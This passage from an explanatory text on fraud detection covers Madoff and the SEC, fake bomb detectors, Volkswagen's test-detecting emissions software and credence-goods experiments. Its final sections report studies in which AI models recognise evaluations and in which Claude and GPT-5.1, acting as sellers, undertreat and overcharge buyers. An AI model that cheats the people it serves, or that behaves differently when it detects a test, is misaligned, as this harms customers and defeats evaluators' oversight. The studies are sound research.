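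The staff were like novices facing two experts who disagreed. They could not easily judge the technical dispute, and Markopolos looked less credible on the surface. His presentation mixed calculations with hearsay. He asked for a reward if one was available, and offered to join an SEC team undercover with a new identity and a disguise. His firm had tried to match Madoff's product, which gave him a possible motive to discredit a rival, although he denied that the two firms were competitors. By the 2005 submission, part of which Skinner (2008) reproduces, he was pointing out that no reward was available in this kind of case, which should have made him more credible because he had less to gain.

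Agreement among other experts should have helped the SEC more, but it did not combine the warnings it received. Staff at another investment firm had worked out that the options trades were impossible, and the hedge fund manager had raised the same doubt. Kotz also found that numerous private firms had looked into Madoff and decided against investing, though they had no power to demand his records. The SEC's Washington and New York teams examined Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until he told one of them.

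Two magazine articles from 2001 were less independent than they looked. When Markopolos emailed the SEC that March, he said journalists at one of the magazines, *MAR/Hedge*, were already using his material. An official who read the article and then his submission might have treated them as independent evidence, even though both drew on his analysis.

The agency's staff could reasonably start from disbelief, because the agency receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and many of them must be mistaken. But they did not need to believe Markopolos to check what he said. Even if an official had thought there was only a 1% chance that he was right about a $3 billion fraud, the expected amount at stake would have been $30 million, and requesting DTC's records would have cost very little. Probably few other tips described so large a fraud and also explained how to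 test for it.

### Who exposes financial fraud

Warnings like these are the most common way for organisations to discover that their staff are stealing from them. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the discovery of 43% of the cases, internal audits 15%, reviews by managers 13% and external audits about 2%. Tips have been the most common means of discovery in every edition since 1996.

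Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These people often see things an auditor does not, such as a colleague's false invoice or a delivery that never arrived. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. In organisations with a formal way to report suspicions, the median fraud lasted 11 months and the median loss was $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in organisations without one. Reporting systems may explain part of the difference, but organisations that set one up probably have better controls in other ways too.

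This survey covers people who misuse their own employer's resources, so Madoff's scheme would not fit easily into it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers more similar cases, all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and concludes that detection "takes a village". An earlier version of the paper (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) reports that employees revealed 19% of the frauds, industry regulators 16%, auditors 14%, the media 14% and the SEC 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud revealed 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate accounting, and slightly more than half afterwards.

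The two sources give similar figures for the share of frauds that employees expose. If employees supplied 55% of the tips and tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds, compared with 19% in the corporate study. Employees have access to information but often little reason to risk their jobs by reporting it. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government increased detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits, and suggested extending them to corporate fraud.

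Kotz does not identify any of the six complaints about Madoff as coming from an employee. Outsiders had worked out a good deal without inside information, but the SEC still needed to act on what they said. ACFE's 43% counts only frauds that a tip uncovered, so it cannot show how many correct tips failed to lead to a discovery. The figure also depends on people being willing to report what they see, and it is unclear whether AI models would report one another.

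### Estimating the frauds nobody finds

These figures cover only detected frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many remain hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. When Enron's fraud became a scandal late that year, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors, journalists and investors betting against these companies had strong reasons to look for fraud.

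The researchers compared how often fraud came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors. They counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, when nobody could have anticipated the extra scrutiny.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 companies in both groups were committing fraud. The intense search exposes 90 frauds per 1,000 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 30 per 1,000 other companies. Dividing 30 by 90 gives an estimate that ordinary scrutiny detects a third of frauds. The true share is 30%, and the estimate is too high because the intense search missed ten frauds. The method therefore tends to overestimate the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny detects.

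The researchers estimate that a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), and that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%). The detection rate depends on what counts as fraud. It ranges from 29%, for frauds that auditors exposed, to 52%, for cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounts.

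The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. Despite the Enron scandal, earlier studies give this some support, since they found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts more often than comparable companies. The securities frauds in the data are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody established intent. If suspicion made former Andersen clients more likely to face weak accusations, the method would exaggerate the amount of hidden fraud.

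### What known frauds can teach

If most frauds stay hidden, the known ones may be a misleading guide to the rest. Suppose there are 100 frauds that need help from several employees and 100 that one person commits alone. Tips expose 60 of the first kind, and audits expose five of the second. Someone who studied the 65 known cases would find that tips exposed 92% of them and that fraudsters nearly always had help. Both findings would be accurate for the known cases, but an organisation that relied on tips alone would miss all 100 lone fraudsters.

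The same problem affects comparisons of detection methods. In ACFE's survey, frauds caught by surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation learned of from the police. ACFE takes such differences as evidence that active searching shortens frauds. It may well, but surveillance may also catch the frauds that are easiest to see, while better-hidden ones continue until the police find them.

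Warning signs are also hard to assess, because ACFE has no figure for how many honest employees show them. It reports that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag. Suppose that one employee in 100 is a fraudster and that 60% of honest employees also show a red flag. Among 10,000 employees, 84 of the 100 fraudsters and 5,940 of the 9,900 honest employees would show one, so a flagged employee would have only a 1.4% chance of being a fraudster.

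Madoff's case has a similar limitation. People suspected him because his returns were too smooth for his strategy. A more careful fraudster could have invented returns that followed the market, perhaps by copying a real fund such as Gateway, a public fund with a similar strategy. Markopolos compared the two and found that Gateway earned 10.27% a year from 1993 to 1999, while Madoff reported 15.62%. A fraudster who copied Gateway's results would have attracted fewer complaints, and we might never have heard of him. But DTC's records would have exposed him just as easily, because he would still have been claiming shares he did not own.

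A regulator could learn more about hidden fraud by choosing some firms at random and checking their records thoroughly. Andersen's collapse accidentally had a similar effect by bringing intense scrutiny to hundreds of companies that nobody had singled out for their own conduct. The SEC received complaints about Madoff and examined him, but it never verified his trades. Until he confessed, his firm would have counted among those the SEC had examined without finding fraud.

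## Fake bomb detectors and Volkswagen's emissions software

The SEC could have exposed Madoff by asking another institution for its records. A more direct way to find out whether a device works is to try it. Such an outcome test protects a receiver only if the test is fair and the device behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Iraq bought thousands of useless bomb detectors that would have failed any fair test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American regulators' tests because their software could detect when they were being tested.

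### The ADE 651

The ADE 651 was a plastic handgrip with a hinged antenna and no battery. James McCormick, the British businessman who sold it, claimed that it ran on static electricity from the user's body and could find explosives, drugs or ivory up to a kilometre away, even through walls or under water. The user inserted a card for a particular substance and walked around, and the antenna was supposed to swing towards that substance. McCormick's company attributed this to "electrostatic magnetic ion attraction". In 2010 a Cambridge University laboratory examined one of the cards for the BBC and found only the kind of tag that shops use to catch shoplifters.

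McCormick's first detector was a novelty golf-ball finder with a new label. He bought 300 of them in 2005 and 2006, according to trial reports quoted in View from LL2's *R v McCormick*. They sold in the United States for less than $20, and the original brochure told customers not to ask how they worked.

In *R v James McCormick*, the trial judge, Hone (2013), said that McCormick had sold more than 7,000 detectors for between $2,500 and $30,000 each, though they cost less than $50 to make. Sales to Iraq alone came to more than $38 million in nearly three years. Soldiers and police used the detectors at checkpoints, often instead of searching vehicles. Hone accepted that nobody could tie the device to a specific death, but he was satisfied that it had in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries. He gave McCormick the maximum sentence of ten years.

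### Why demonstrations convinced buyers

The antenna swung freely, so a slight tilt of the wrist was enough to move it. People make such movements without noticing, especially when they expect something to happen. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect. An operator who knows the explosives are in the left-hand box will tend to tilt the grip to the left, and will feel as if the antenna moved by itself. The salesman doesn't need to cheat, and sceptical buyers who try the device themselves may get the same result. The president of the company that sold Sniffex, a similar device, once tried it at a public meeting. It failed to find the explosives when the user did not know where they were.

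Users also had explanations for failures. An Iraqi police officer told a reporter that the ADE 651 did not work properly if its user was tense. When it kept pointing at people wearing perfume, McCormick said that fragrances contained traces of explosive. Excuses like these make a useless device look much better. Suppose a salesman hides a sample in one of four boxes and the antenna points to a box at random. It will be right 25% of the time, but if he can explain away a miss and try again, up to three attempts in all, he has a 58% chance of at least one success.

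Experience at checkpoints could be just as misleading. Suppose that 1,000 cars carrying bombs pass through a city's checkpoints, and that soldiers search one car in ten, choosing the cars that the antenna points at. They will find about 100 bombs and miss about 900, just as they would if they chose cars at random. Yet officials can truthfully say that soldiers using the detector found 100 bombs. Iraq's interior minister defended the ADE 651 by saying that it had prevented or detected more than 16,000 bombs. Even if that number was accurate, it was no evidence that the device worked. To get such evidence, the ministry would have had to search some of the cars that the antenna did not point at as well, and compare how often the two groups contained bombs.

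### How a blind test settles the matter

A fair test keeps the operator from knowing the answer. One person hides explosives in one of four identical boxes, chosen at random, and leaves. The operator then comes in with the detector and picks a box, and they repeat this many times. The test must also be double-blind, meaning that no one in the room with the operator knows the answer either, because a glance might give it away.

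A useless device has a one in four chance of picking the right box. It will be right twice in a row one time in 16, five times in a row about one time in 1,000, and ten times in a row about one time in a million. Real detectors make mistakes too, so demanding a perfect score would be unfair. The table compares a useless device with a real detector that picks the right box 80% of the time.

| Correct picks in 20 trials | Chance that a useless device does at least this well | Chance that the real detector does |
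|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 0.09% | 99% |
| 15 | 0.0004% | 80% |

A pass mark of 12 would therefore almost always give the right answer. Buyer and seller should agree on the pass mark and the number of trials beforehand. The operator should also do a practice run with the boxes open to confirm that the device is working that day, which leaves him fewer excuses if it then fails the test.

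The tester does not need to know that electrostatic magnetic ion attraction does not exist. The test also costs very little compared with a $30,000 detector. Some of McCormick's customers did check his claims. The United Nations force in Lebanon had bought five detectors when his company offered it another 80. The company declined to provide evidence that they worked and suggested that the UN run its own tests. The UN did, and after two days it concluded that the device was unfit for use. A Belgian police force tried one on cars for several months and found no drugs with it.

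A blind test can't show whether the seller is lying, because the device would fail even if the seller sincerely believed in it. The relabelled golf-ball finders are better evidence of lying, and the jury concluded that McCormick knew his detectors did not work.

### Authority, social proof and the buyer's stake in being right

McCormick's sales methods had much in common with those of street swindlers. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) sets out seven principles that explain why people fall for scams. The principles are drawn from hundreds of scams in a BBC television series, whose presenters, including Wilson, tricked members of the public on hidden camera and then returned their money. Because the scams were staged for entertainment and not as a controlled experiment, they show that the methods can work but not how often. The article does not discuss bomb detectors,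 but several of its principles fit McCormick's case.

People tend to obey authority. In one scam, a presenter posing as a policeman told a jeweller that he needed a necklace and some cash as evidence, and the jeweller handed them over. McCormick falsely claimed to belong to an international association of bomb technicians and used its logo. After a ministry bought his detectors, commanders assured their soldiers that the devices worked. Stajano and Wilson suggest that police and soldiers are especially vulnerable to this deception because they are trained to respect rank.

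People also feel safer when others are taking the same risk, which psychologists call social proof. In three-card monte, a street game in which players bet on which of three cards is the winner, most of the other players are accomplices who pretend to win. McCormick had real customers. He said 20 countries had acquired the detector, and told the court that none of his customers had complained. But some countries may have bought it because others had, and a police force that has wasted its money may not want to admit it.

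Buyers also had a stake in having been right. Stajano and Wilson don't include this among their seven principles, but they compare their list with the psychologist Robert Cialdini's, which includes people's desire to stay consistent with what they have already said and done. Iraqi officials who admitted that the detectors were useless would have been admitting that they had left checkpoints unprotected. British police arrested McCormick in January 2010, and the government banned exports of the device to Iraq the same month. A senior Iraqi official responded that the British had arrested McCormick for refusing to reveal how the device worked. Some checkpoints were still using the detectors when McCormick went to prison, according to BBC News' *Fake bomb detector seller James McCormick jailed*. Iraq's prime minister ordered the police to stop using fake detectors in July 2016, after another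 bombing in Baghdad.

Bribery gave some officials a reason to defend the purchase. General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the interior ministry's counter-explosives unit, said his staff had tested the detectors several times and found them successful. An Iraqi court later convicted him of taking millions of dollars in bribes from McCormick. The ministry's inspector general said he had advised against the purchase in 2008. Iraq's failure to run a fair test was therefore not just due to gullibility, and an outcome test protects soldiers only if whoever arranges it wants to know the result.

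### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets emissions limits. Technicians measure the exhaust while the car runs on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still. They follow a published drive cycle, which specifies how fast the car should go at each moment. Using the same cycle for every car lets regulators compare them fairly. Publishing it lets manufacturers check their own cars in advance, but also lets a dishonest manufacturer learn exactly what a test looks like.

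Volkswagen later admitted what it had done in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet a strict new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, and still make a car that enough people would want to buy. The engineers wrote software that worked as follows:

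1. It monitored how someone was driving the car and looked for the standard drive cycles.
2. If it found one, it ran the car in "dyno mode", in which the emissions controls worked well enough to meet the limit.
3. Otherwise it ran the car in a "street mode" with much weaker controls, and the car emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Some engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught.

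In 2012 parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in dyno mode on the road, which put too much strain on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. They also made it monitor the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that the update would improve their cars.

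Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, used a similar trick in its larger engines, which injected less AdBlue in normal driving than in tests. AdBlue is a mixture of urea and water that helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Using less of it meant the car could have a smaller AdBlue tank, which left more room in the boot, and could go longer between services. Volkswagen sold about 585,000 cars with cheating software in the United States.

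### What the road tests found

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted each car with portable equipment that analysed its exhaust as it drove. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported their results without naming the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that two were Volkswagens. The table shows average emissions of nitrogen oxides in grams per kilometre, for which the limit was 0.043.

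| Test | Volkswagen A | Volkswagen B | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle in the laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego streets | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco streets | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

Both Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory. On the hill route, car A emitted 35 times the limit and 68 times as much as in its laboratory test. On an additional drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, car B averaged six times the limit.

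Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. They ran the portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments while testing car B, and it gave a slightly lower figure for nitrogen oxides (0.015 against 0.018), so it was not reading too high. None of the cars had a fault code. Diesel cars usually emit more nitrogen oxides when the engine is cold, but the road tests began with warm engines, which should have lowered the emissions.

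The routes were probably not unreasonably demanding, since the third car stayed fairly close to the limit on most of them. But that car also emitted almost ten times the limit in the hills, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone. They suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst, or might be using less urea solution so that owners could refill it less often. The second idea was close to what Audi's engineers had done with their larger engines.

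The ICCT awarded the project about $69,000, according to a conference presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

### Seventeen months of explanations

The road tests showed regulators that the cars emitted far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. They asked Volkswagen, which knew much more about its cars than they did, to explain the difference.

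Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer the regulators' questions. By late April its members had briefed a supervisor on the fines the company might face if regulators discovered the software. Supervisors decided to hide it while appearing to cooperate. Over the next year Volkswagen offered the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's regulator, a series of repairs and false explanations. It blamed driving patterns and technical problems, among other things, and these explanations were hard to dismiss because both do affect emissions.

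CARB responded by asking more specific questions and running more tests of its own. Regulators eventually threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which the company could not sell without certification. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for keeping the software secret at a meeting with CARB. One employee ignored those instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September, and the EPA announced it on 18 September.

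CARB had spent months trying to find out why Volkswagen's smaller diesels passed in the laboratory and failed on the road, but it accepted a statement from Audi, part of the same group, about the larger ones. In January 2015 it refused to approve the larger-engined 2016 models until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi told CARB on 24 March that they did not, and CARB approved them the next day. In November the EPA announced that these cars had cheating software too.

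### Tests the sender can recognise

The ADE 651 would have failed a blind test even if McCormick had known the date months in advance, because it could not detect anything. Volkswagen's cars could meet the emissions limit, and did so when the software recognised a test. A test that the sender can recognise may therefore show what the sender can do, but it is poor evidence of what the sender does the rest of the time. The regulators' instruments were accurate, so measuring the same drive cycle more carefully would have given the regulators the same wrong impression.

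Blinding the people who ran the test would not have helped either. Blinding stops an operator's knowledge from influencing the result, but the regulators needed to stop the car's software from distinguishing a test from ordinary driving. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA wrote to manufacturers that it might test any car under conditions typical of normal use, in addition to the standard cycles. The letter (Bunker 2015, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*) did not specify the new tests. Software cannot look for a drive cycle that its programmers have never seen, although it could still detect that nobody was turning the steering wheel. A regulator could check for that by repeating the standard cycle while someone turned the wheel. The emissions of a car without such software should barely change. The drawback of unspecified tests is that an honest manufacturer can't check in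 advance that its car will pass.

AI models can often recognise tests too. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did best. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess another model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which does not establish that they behave differently during one.

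## Mechanics, dentists and other sellers who both diagnose and repair

A car owner can tell whether her car runs after a repair, but not whether a cheaper repair would have worked. This makes a car repair a credence good, like Fata's treatments. According to Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. The term distinguished such purchases from clothes, which customers can judge by looking at them before buying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it.

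Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use a car with a leaking cooler to explain how the seller of a credence good can cheat:

- In undertreatment, the mechanic replaces only a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, and the leak soon returns.
- In overtreatment, he replaces the cooler when a new gasket would have stopped the leak.
- In overcharging, he fits a gasket and bills for a cooler.

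Checking whether the car works after the repair catches only undertreatment, because a customer who was sold unnecessary repairs also drives away in a working car and may well recommend the garage to her friends.

### Sending in planted customers

Known frauds like Madoff's cannot show how common cheating is. To measure that, economists have sent sellers a customer whose problem the economists already knew. They chose the sellers without waiting for a complaint, so they could count the honest ones too.

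Taxi rides are perhaps the clearest test, since a detour is easy to measure and a professional driver is unlikely to make a long one by mistake. In Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues' *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), undercover passengers took 348 rides on 16 routes in Athens. They worked in groups of three, leaving for the same destination a minute or two apart so that they met similar traffic. One passenger in each group only named the destination, in Greek. Another added, also in Greek, that they didn't know the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that they didn't know Greek fares either. Hidden GPS loggers recorded each route, and the researchers used the data to calculate the correct fare.

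*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that taxi drivers took passengers who admitted not knowing the city on detours about twice as long as those they gave apparent locals. Drivers overcharged about 20% of foreigners and about 5% of Greek speakers. They apparently adjusted the type of cheating to what each passenger could not check, though most drivers were honest. A 2011 working paper by Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, based on the first 174 rides, also found more cheating of passengers who looked rich, but that effect disappeared in the full study.

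Computer repair shops cheated more when they thought insurance would pay. In an experiment described in Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), researchers took computers with the same faulty memory module to 61 Austrian shops and told half of them that the repair was insured. Repairs cost 80% more for the insured customers, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer attribute the difference mostly to charges for time the technicians had not worked, and partly to unnecessary parts. Incompetence probably doesn't explain it, because incompetent shops should have been about as common in both groups.

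Honest error is harder to rule out in a Swiss study by Gottschalk and colleagues, in which one patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists. Fifty of them (27.8%) recommended treatment, and they did so more often when the patient seemed to have lower social status. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count all 50 recommendations as fraudulent. But if something about this patient's teeth looked like decay, some honest dentists could have made the same mistake. The difference by social status is better evidence of dishonesty, though a dentist might also sincerely expect poorer patients to neglect their teeth.

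Henry Schneider took a test car to garages in the United States, and more than half of the repairs they made were unnecessary. The garages also missed defects that needed urgent attention. A greedy mechanic has little reason to miss a repair he could charge for, so the missed defects suggest that at least some of the mechanics were incompetent. Balafoutas and colleagues note that Schneider said he could not rule out incompetence.

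These studies therefore measure how often ordinary sellers give bad service more reliably than how often they lie.

### A market with known payoffs

Dulleck and colleagues built a credence-goods market in the laboratory to find out which rules would protect customers. In it, 936 students played as buyers or sellers for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and did not know which. The seller posted prices for a cheap treatment and an expensive one, and the buyer decided whether to trade. The seller learned what the problem was only after that decision.

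The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 points and solved both small and large ones. The buyer got 10 points if the problem was solved and nothing if it wasn't, but had to pay either way. If the buyer and seller did not trade, each got 1.6 points.

The most common prices in the experiment were 6 for a small problem and 8 for a big one. At those prices, an honest seller would earn 4 points from a small problem (6 − 2) and 2 from a big one (8 − 6), or 3 on average. The buyer would also average 3 points.

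With no rule, a selfish seller gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges 8 for it, earning 6 points each time. A buyer with a small problem gains 2 points and one with a big problem loses 8. The average loss is 3 points, so a sensible buyer doesn't buy.

The researchers then added two rules, separately and together. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem but can still overcharge. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment the seller gave, so the seller must charge the right price for it. The buyer still cannot tell whether it was the treatment she needed.

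| Rule | Prices | What a selfish seller does | Seller's average | Buyer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 and 8 | Gives the cheap treatment and charges 8 | 6 | −3 |
| Liability | 6 and 8 | Solves the problem and always charges 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Verifiability | 6 and 8 | Always gives the cheap treatment and charges 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Verifiability | 6 and 10 | Gives the right treatment at its posted price | 4 | 2 |

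Verifiability doesn't prevent cheating at prices of 6 and 8, because the seller makes 4 points on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. At 6 and 10 the seller makes 4 points on either and has no reason to cheat. A buyer who works this out will accept 6 and 10 and refuse other prices, so selfish sellers should post 6 and 10. In theory, then, the market collapses without a rule, and liability and verifiability are equally good at preventing this.

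### What the students did

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Big problems undertreated | Small problems overcharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | not possible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | not possible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | not possible | not possible |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability made almost no difference. Sellers hardly ever posted prices that gave them the same profit on both treatments. About 95% of the price pairs under verifiability made undertreatment more profitable, and many buyers accepted them anyway.

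Sellers sometimes cheated even when they had nothing to gain by it. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller makes 2 points on either treatment. A buyer with a small problem gains 6 points from the cheap treatment and 2 from the expensive one, yet sellers gave the expensive one 38% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than the buyer and so lowered the buyer's earnings to match their own.

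Other sellers were more honest than the theory predicts. With no rule, 27% of them gave the right treatment in every round. This is limited evidence of honesty, because at the observed rate of trade the average seller met only about four buyers with big problems.

Buyers were too trusting. Without liability, they averaged about 1 point a round, though they could have earned 1.6 by never trading. They were also slow to learn, partly because a buyer with a small problem could not find out that the seller would have undertreated a big one. After a seller had undertreated them, 32% still traded in the next round.

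Liability looks more effective in the laboratory than it would be elsewhere, because the software made undertreatment impossible. A court has to establish that the treatment was inadequate, which is difficult if the complaint is lingering pain or if the patient ignored the doctor's advice. Doctors who are unsure of a diagnosis may also overtreat for fear of being sued, whereas the sellers in the experiment always knew what was wrong.

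Verifiability may still be useful for the narrower purpose of checking that a repair was done. Balafoutas advises drivers to ask for their old parts back, while Dulleck and colleagues say this cannot solve the underlying problem. Both are right, since getting an old gasket back shows that the mechanic replaced it but not that it needed replacing.

### Competition, reputation and second opinions

In some versions of the experiment, buyers could choose among four sellers. With no rule, buyers could compare prices but couldn't tell which sellers were honest, so sellers competed on price. This competition raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 73% and cut the average price from 7.1 points to 5.4. But sellers undertreated 73% of big problems, and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains.

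In other versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. With no rule, this raised trade to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers undertreated as often as before. Competition, reputation and verifiability together did better, with 36% undertreatment and 46% of the possible gains, but still much worse than liability alone.

Field evidence on reputation is mixed. The garages in Schneider's study treated customers who seemed likely to return no better than one-off visitors. Rasch and Waibel analysed a motoring association's tests of German garages and found more overcharging at garages that cared less about their reputation. They also found less overcharging at garages that were more competent or faced more competition.

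Reputation can also reward inaccurate diagnoses. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied emissions inspections in California and found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Those drivers may have just wanted a pass, and an inspector who passes too many cars will seem excellent to them even though other people have to breathe the exhaust.

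Customers might instead try to reduce the knowledge gap. A Swiss study found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Balafoutas suggests that patients mention a fictitious doctor in the family. Partial knowledge may not be enough, though. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, found that looking up the fault online in advance did not improve customers' results, but using online ratings to choose a repair shop did.

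A little knowledge can even make a customer easier to cheat. In a model Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a selfish seller cheats less often because customers sometimes refuse an expensive recommendation. Customers who already have reason to think their problem is serious are less likely to refuse, so the seller cheats them more often. Monica Flagg was in a similar position when she arrived at Fata's clinic with a worrying test result.

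She could have sought a second opinion, and the Swiss dentists give a rough idea of how much that would have helped. If the healthy patient had picked two of the 180 at random, there was an 8% chance that both would recommend treatment, down from 28% with a single dentist, but a 40% chance that they would disagree. The patient would then be in the position of Goldman's novice, choosing between two experts who might both earn money from treatment. A second dentist who charged only for the opinion would have no financial reason to recommend unnecessary work.

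### AI models as sellers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, in the seller's role. He kept the costs and values from the earlier experiment but had four sellers compete for four buyers in a single round. He gave some AI sellers no objective and told others to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two players' total payoff.

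At first the buyers were also copies of the model. They all traded under liability, but none traded under verifiability or with no rule, whatever the sellers' objective, because they expected sellers to cheat and prices were too high to justify the risk.

They were right about the sellers pursuing their own payoff, which undertreated and overcharged whenever the rules allowed. Sellers with no stated objective also cheated. Sellers told to be fair were mostly honest when there was no rule, but undertreated about half of the big problems under verifiability. Those maximising the total payoff gave the right treatment, but under liability they overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging was consistent with their instructions, because it moves points from the buyer to the seller and leaves the total unchanged.

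Human sellers in the same one-round game were much more honest, and only 15% to 20% chose to overcharge. But the students in the 2011 experiment overcharged 79% of the time when they competed with no rule, so the model's relative honesty depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

Erlei also had people buy from AI sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff. With no rule, between 44% and 50% of buyers traded with AI sellers, compared with 66% who traded with human sellers. Under liability, 77% or 78% of buyers traded, whether the seller was an AI or a human. The AI sellers mostly kept more of the gains than human sellers did. Under liability, AI sellers given no earlier market data earned 12.4 points per group of four, compared with 5.2 for human sellers.

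One result under verifiability is particularly worrying. When Erlei gave the model 300 records of human trades, it copied the prices that theory associates with honest treatment. It posted prices of 4 and 8, which gave it the same profit on either treatment. About two-thirds of human buyers accepted, as many as traded with human sellers. The model then gave everyone the cheap treatment, although it gained nothing from this, and buyers with big problems lost 4 points instead of gaining 2.

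### Showing buyers the seller's instructions

In another experiment, human sellers could let the model make their decisions. Most did, especially when they could choose its objective. They most often chose self-interest or total payoff, while about 20% chose fairness.

With no rule, telling buyers which objective each seller had chosen raised the share of buyers who traded from 66% to 80%. The share of sellers who chose a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11%, and the share who chose one maximising the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%. The market achieved 74% of its maximum income, compared with 52% when the objectives were hidden. Disclosure also helped buyers when every model was self-interested, because fewer of them traded (56% instead of 70%).

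Disclosure may be hard to reproduce outside the experiment, where Erlei guaranteed that the objective shown was the one the model had received. A real seller could advertise one instruction and use another. Sellers would have had good reason to do this, since with no rule they earned most when their models were self-interested and buyers did not know it. Liability similarly worked because the experimenter enforced it, which leaves open whether it could bind an AI model elsewhere.

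### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers, and had some groups play 16 rounds. At first most buyers refused to trade with self-interested sellers. Prices then fell, and from the fourth round almost all buyers traded, even though the sellers kept cheating. The table shows how often sellers chose to undertreat big problems, alongside the figures for the students in 2011.

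| Seller | No rule | No rule, with reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
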